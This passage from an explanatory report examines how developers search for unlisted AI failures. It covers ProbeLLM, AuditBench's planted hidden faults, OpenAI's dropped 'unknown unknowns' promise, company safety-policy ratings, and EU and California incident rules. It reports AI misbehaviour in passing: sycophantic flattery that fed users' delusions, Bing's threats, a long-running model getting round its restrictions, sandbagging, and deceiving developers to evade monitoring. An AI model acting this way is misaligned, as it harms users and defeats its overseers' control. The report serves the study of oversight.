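A proposal passes the test if it helps the second model tell the versions apart, so a passing proposal may include a mistaken difference alongside several real ones.

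Each proposal cost about nine cents, so all 200 for one change would cost roughly $18. A developer could easily afford to run the method on every update, using recent user conversations as prompts. It might well have detected the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update, which affected ordinary replies. It would be much worse at finding rare faults. If a new fault appears in one reply in 1,000, a group of 20 replies has only a 2% chance of containing an example. Across 200 groups there would be about four examples, probably all in different groups, so no group would show a pattern.

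### Scattered errors and recurring failures

A search can return hundreds of wrong answers without showing what they have in common. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a *failure case*, which is one wrong answer, from a *failure mode*, which is a recurring pattern of errors with a shared cause. For instance, one miscount of the days between two dates is a failure case. If the model miscounts whenever the period includes 29 February, engineers have a failure mode that they can test for and repair.

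ProbeLLM builds on the same idea as the bandit algorithm, but it writes new questions instead of choosing from an existing set. A language model writes the questions, either on a new subject or as variations on an earlier question, and uses web searches and code to establish the correct answers. A scoring rule like the bandit's favours lines of questioning that have often led to errors or have barely been tried.

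Software then groups the errors, using both the question and a description of what went wrong. This should bring together similar mistakes about different subjects. Finally, a language model compares errors at the edge of each group with similar questions that the tested model answered correctly, and describes where the failure begins and ends.

Huang and colleagues compared the errors ProbeLLM found with errors on existing benchmarks. For DeepSeek-V3.2, ProbeLLM's 108 errors formed 10 groups, while 121 benchmark errors formed only 4. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ProbeLLM's 149 errors formed 11 groups, while 228 benchmark errors formed 2. ProbeLLM had fewer errors in both cases, so the number of errors does not explain the extra groups. But some of the variety was built in, because ProbeLLM is designed to ask about subjects it has not yet covered.

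The researchers still classed 32% to 51% of errors as noise, meaning they fitted no pattern, across the five models they report. On one small Llama model the share was 37%, compared with 61% and 77% for two older search methods.

ProbeLLM has a correct answer for each question but no complete list of the model's failure modes, so these experiments do not show what share of them it finds. It also needs questions with verifiable answers, so it could reveal that a model is bad at a certain kind of physics problem, but not that the model flatters people or encourages a delusion.

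### Can a planted fault stand in for a natural one?

AuditBench can show whether an investigator recognises faults that someone thought to plant, such as flattery or a secret loyalty, but a harm that nobody has named might be harder to recognise. The risk of missing such a harm is greater when similar models help plant the faults and search for them. A version of Claude wrote the conversations that taught many of the AuditBench models their behaviour, and another version did the investigating, so a kind of harm that Claude models tend to overlook could be missing from both the test and the search.

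Planting a fault can also make it unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. A fault that develops over months of ordinary training may not produce such a change.

If a method misses planted faults, that is usually a good reason not to trust it to find natural ones. There are exceptions. The AuditBench models were specially trained to hide their behaviour, whereas GPT-4o flattered its users openly, so an investigator that does badly on AuditBench might still catch a fault like GPT-4o's. A high score is harder to interpret, because the planted faults may have been easy to find in ways that nobody noticed.

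Researchers can make the test more natural by planting a cause and letting the fault develop by itself. Lakkaraju and colleagues left white dogs out of a classifier's training photos. They never taught it to make a particular mistake, but they could still use the photo labels to identify wrong answers. With language models, it is harder to let faults develop naturally and still know what they all are. The researchers who edited ten facts did not anticipate the drift towards Albanian politics, but nobody knows how many other side effects the edits had.

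Even imperfect detection rates help in judging a clean audit, because they can replace the invented rates in the earlier GPT-5.4 example. If the chance of a hidden fault starts at 30%, as in that example, a clean result lowers it to about 15% at AuditBench's best overall detection rate (58%), but only to 25% at the rate for the hardest group (22%). Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their models best represent the difficulty of auditing future systems, so a careful developer would have to consider both the 15% and 25% figures.

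## What have developers promised, and what does the law require, about unlisted risks?

Searching for unknown failures is voluntary unless a developer has promised to do it or a law requires it. OpenAI once included this search in its official safety policy but later removed it. Other companies' policies barely mention it. European and Californian rules now impose some duties, and they differ most in which harms a company must report.

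### OpenAI's promise, 2023 to 2025

In December 2023, while its Preparedness Challenge was still open for entries, OpenAI (2023) adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks. One of the framework's five elements was "seeking out unknown-unknowns". The others were testing for known risks, limits on what the company could deploy or develop, a team to do the work and a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company.

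The framework tracked four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set out how a new category could join it:

1. The Preparedness team watches for new dangers, partly by following research and monitoring how people misuse the models.
2. If it finds one, it proposes new wording for the framework, with the evidence for and against, in its monthly report.
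3. The Safety Advisory Group assesses the proposal and passes it to the company's leadership.
4. The leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI also had a fast track for severe risks that developed suddenly. Together, these commitments gave a named team the job of looking for unlisted risks and a way to turn a discovery into a new test, neither of which existed for Allan Brooks's complaint in 2025. But the promise covered only catastrophic risks, and the monitoring it described was aimed at misuse, so a chatbot that harmed a well-meaning user could easily fall outside it. OpenAI also set no method or minimum effort for the search and did not promise to publish what the team found.

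The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April and has no such element. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A risk must meet five criteria to be added. The table applies these criteria to ChatGPT's encouragement of delusions, a harm that OpenAI was only beginning to notice that spring.

| Criterion | What it requires | Would the delusions have met it in April 2025? |
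|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the capability to severe harm | Only for harm to individuals |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | No, OpenAI had no standard test for them |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not on the evidence available |
| Net new | Impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Arguably |
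| Instantaneous or irremediable | Felt at once, or impossible to put right | Mostly not, since they grew over weeks and some people recovered |

An unknown unknown cannot meet the first two criteria, because nobody can trace the path to a harm they have not thought of, or build a test for it. The criteria are a sensible way to choose what to measure before every release, but they do not help anyone find new risks. OpenAI still promised to review the tracked categories periodically and when it learned significant new information, drawing on its own research and outside experts. The company can therefore add a risk that somebody has noticed, but it no longer explicitly assigns a team to look for new ones.

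The new version also introduced five *research categories* for dangers that OpenAI had named but could not yet measure well or did not consider direct risks: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. These categories mostly cover risks that OpenAI had already foreseen, but they can still be useful. "Long-range autonomy" and "undermining safeguards" come close to describing what OpenAI's long-running model did about a year later.

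OpenAI's change log lists twelve key changes, including minor ones such as dropping the labels "low" and "medium", but not the removal of the promise about unknown unknowns, which a reader would notice only by comparing the two versions. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Ten days later it finished rolling out the flattering version of GPT-4o. The old promise would probably not have stopped the rollout, because staff already knew about sycophancy and nobody classed it as a catastrophic risk.

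OpenAI also removed persuasion from the list, arguing that it did not meet the new definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The company said it would address persuasion through its rules for models, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive", since a need for action by society does not excuse the company from acting too.

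### Did OpenAI keep the promise?

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on LessWrong, Zach Stein-Perlman welcomed the removal of the unknown unknowns element, writing that it "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it". He made the remark in a footnote and gave no evidence for it, but he also accused OpenAI of ignoring two more specific promises it made in 2023, to have independent auditors check its test scores and to test versions of its models fine-tuned for misuse.

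A developer can usefully promise to look for risks it hasn't specified. Drug regulators have long collected reports of side effects that nobody predicted, and a developer could likewise specify who searches, how often and in which records. OpenAI's version was poorly drafted because it lacked those details, so almost any amount of looking would have satisfied it.

OpenAI did search for unknown unknowns in the first few months, when it ran the Preparedness Challenge as part of that work. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards had no separate headings in 2023 but did by 2025, so somebody at the company must have made a case for adding them. Safety researchers were already familiar with both topics, however, and OpenAI has not said whether its search contributed to their addition.

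Stronger evidence of open-ended searching appeared in 2026, when the promise was no longer in place. That year OpenAI published its search for conversations with worsening moods and its deployment simulations, both of which can find faults that are on no list. The company evidently did not need a written promise to do this work. A promise would matter if the company lost interest, because it can end a voluntary search without telling anyone.

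OpenAI continued to use its Preparedness Framework. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, it called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August, it used the framework to judge Astra's hacking ability.

### How twelve companies' policies score

OpenAI's 2025 framework is one of twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. The companies published these frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, and 10% means it barely acknowledges it.

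All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% for identifying unknown risks. Amazon and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". None of the twelve committed to a process for finding unknown risks. Overall scores were also low, with a median of 18% and a maximum of 34%, but this was one of the weakest areas.

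Meta did better on two related criteria about new risks after a model's release. It scored 50% for describing regular exercises and workshops to identify such risks, although it did not say how often it would hold them. It scored 75% for explaining how a new risk could enter its assessments, including "entirely new risk domains". But that process starts only when a model could enable somebody to carry out a whole threat scenario, so a model that did slow or partial harm might never trigger it.

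A July 2025 score sheet from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, uses similar criteria. It gives OpenAI 3% for identifying unknown risks, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI 0%. OpenAI's 3% comes from two scores of 10%, one for the expertise of its own staff and one for the time and access it gives outside testers. OpenAI scored zero for its method of searching for unknown risks.

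The sheet also gives this subject little weight. Identifying unknown risks counts for 20% of the marks for risk identification, which in turn counts for 25% of the total:

0.20 × 0.25 = 5%

A company that ignored unknown risks could therefore still score 95%. If companies respond to such ratings, they have more to gain from almost any other improvement.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had promised in these policies, not what they do. Anthropic, for instance, described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper but got no credit because its policy did not mention the practice, and the researchers could not tell whether it had continued. A company could also get credit for a promise it does not keep. xAI promised to share its test results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. The criteria also don't measure the quality of a search for risks, so a firm commitment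 to a badly designed one could score well.

SaferAI is not a fully independent assessor. Campos and Papadatos worked on both the assessment and the standard behind it, and SaferAI helped G42 write its policy, which came third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose the G42 connection and published their reasons for all 780 scores. They also acknowledge that the standard is aspirational, because it borrows from industries with decades of practice, such as aviation and nuclear power. A demanding standard could explain why no company scored 90%, but not the scores of 0–10%, which a company could have improved on simply by describing a process.

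### Anthropic's new policy and the latest grades

The assessment used Anthropic's policy of May 2025. In February 2026 the company replaced it with what Anthropic (2026) calls a comprehensive rewrite, and by July it had revised the new version four times. The July text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for four dangers:

- help with making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
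- help with developing new ones
- misaligned AI in high-stakes settings
- AI that automates research in key fields, including AI research itself

The policy names all four of these dangers, but parts of it are more open-ended. Anthropic now has to publish *risk reports*, which assess the overall risk from its models as well as their capabilities. It aims to have independent outsiders review the reports. A reviewer who judges overall risk has more reason to ask which risks are missing than one who checks a score against a threshold.

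Anthropic also plans to have "eyes on everything" in its own AI development. Staff would log all critical work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that conflicts with the company's published description of how Claude should behave. Searching for departures from intended behaviour can catch faults that nobody has listed as risks, as OpenAI's comparisons with its Model Spec did. But the logs would cover work inside the company, not conversations with the public.

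The policy deliberately covers only the catastrophic risks that Anthropic considers most important. The company deals with other harms through its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society. Finding something like the conversations that distorted people's view of reality would therefore not necessarily lead to action under this policy.

The newest comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, in which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Each grade covers four indicators, only one of which is risk identification, so Anthropic's B− does not show how well it looks for unlisted risks.

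The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. The change matters for unlisted risks because a pause gives staff time to understand a danger they have no test or safeguard for, as it did when OpenAI paused its long-running model. Anthropic points out that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but because such a pause is optional, outsiders can't hold the company to it.

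### What the European rules require

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose *systemic risks*, meaning risks that the most capable models could have large effects across society. Companies can show they comply by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code's safety chapter comes closer to requiring a search for unlisted risks than any of the twelve company policies do.

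The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory must also consider what other systemic risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using what it has learned from monitoring its models and from serious incidents and near misses.

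Signatories must also include open-ended testing in their evaluations to find unexpected behaviour. The Code presents this testing as a way to understand systemic risks better, so a company might confine it to risks it has already identified. After release, signatories must monitor their models. The Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, opening anonymous reporting channels, running bug bounties and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy.

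The duty to report serious incidents is the most useful one for harms of an unfamiliar kind, because the Act defines an incident mainly by its result. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

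A company must report serious harm even if it did not anticipate the cause. If a chatbot led someone into a delusion that ended in death, the company would have to report it even if no risk list mentioned delusions. Under the Code, it would normally have ten days from learning that its model was involved, or fifteen days for serious harm to mental or physical health.

The company still has to learn of the case and connect it to its model. If a support worker files a message like Brooks's under account settings, that won't start an investigation. A harm that leads to none of these results, such as growing dependence on a chatbot among millions of people, might never produce a reportable incident.

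### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Developers must also report *critical safety incidents* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

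The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become reality
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

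A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

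This definition excludes many unfamiliar harms. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides, each in a separate conversation, more than 50 people would have died, but not in a single incident, and the chatbot would have done none of the three things on the list. The word "foreseeable" excludes fewer risks than it seems to, because a risk can be foreseeable even if the company did not foresee it. By contrast, the European definition of systemic risk covers actual harmful effects as well as reasonably foreseeable ones.

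The next table applies a plain reading of both sets of rules to the four failures described earlier, as if they happened now and fell within each law's scope. Regulators or courts might read the rules differently.

| Failure | A serious incident in the EU? | A critical safety incident in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Bing's threats and declarations of love | Only if someone came to serious harm | No |
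| GPT-4o's flattery | Only if someone came to serious harm | No |
| Delusions that ended in death or a stay in hospital | Probably, if the company linked the case to its model | Probably not |
| A long-running model that got round its restrictions | Only if it caused one of the listed results | Perhaps, if it deceived its developer and showed a higher catastrophic risk |

Only the delusions would clearly have a good chance of reaching a regulator, and only in Europe. The case of the long-running model perhaps shows the most worrying gap in the rules. OpenAI caught the behaviour before it did serious damage, which is when a warning would be most useful to other developers. It published an account of what happened, but neither set of rules would clearly have required it to report the behaviour.

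### How OpenAI applies the rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets both sets of rules. It covers the four risks named in the European Code, including manipulation, which returns to a formal OpenAI policy a year after persuasion was removed from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Its definition focuses on coordinated campaigns, such as influence operations and election interference, which are quite different from a chatbot flattering one person into a delusion.

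OpenAI defines systemic risk here as "foreseeable and material" risk of severe harm and says the definition "currently addresses" the four categories. The document doesn't describe a separate search for other categories, but it is a public summary, and the version for European regulators may contain more.

The part on incidents is broader than the part on risks. OpenAI lists several ways it may learn of an incident, including automatic monitoring, employees' concerns, support tickets, outside reporting forms and the press. Staff then assess how serious it is, investigate the cause and decide whether the law requires a report. A message like Brooks's should now reach the staff who decide whether it describes a safety incident, if whoever opens the ticket recognises it as one.

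OpenAI also promises to reconsider its published assessment of a model if something, such as a serious incident, seriously undermines the reasons for accepting the model's risks. For its most capable models, it will decide every six months whether an update is needed. It will review the framework itself at least once a year and publish any material changes, and its reasons for them, within 30 days. If OpenAI applied the same rule to the Preparedness Framework, it would have to explain dropping an element as important as the unknown unknowns.

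California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to promise little. For example, a developer that skipped a monthly search of its usage records for new kinds of harm could be fined if it had promised to do those searches, but not if it had made no such promise.
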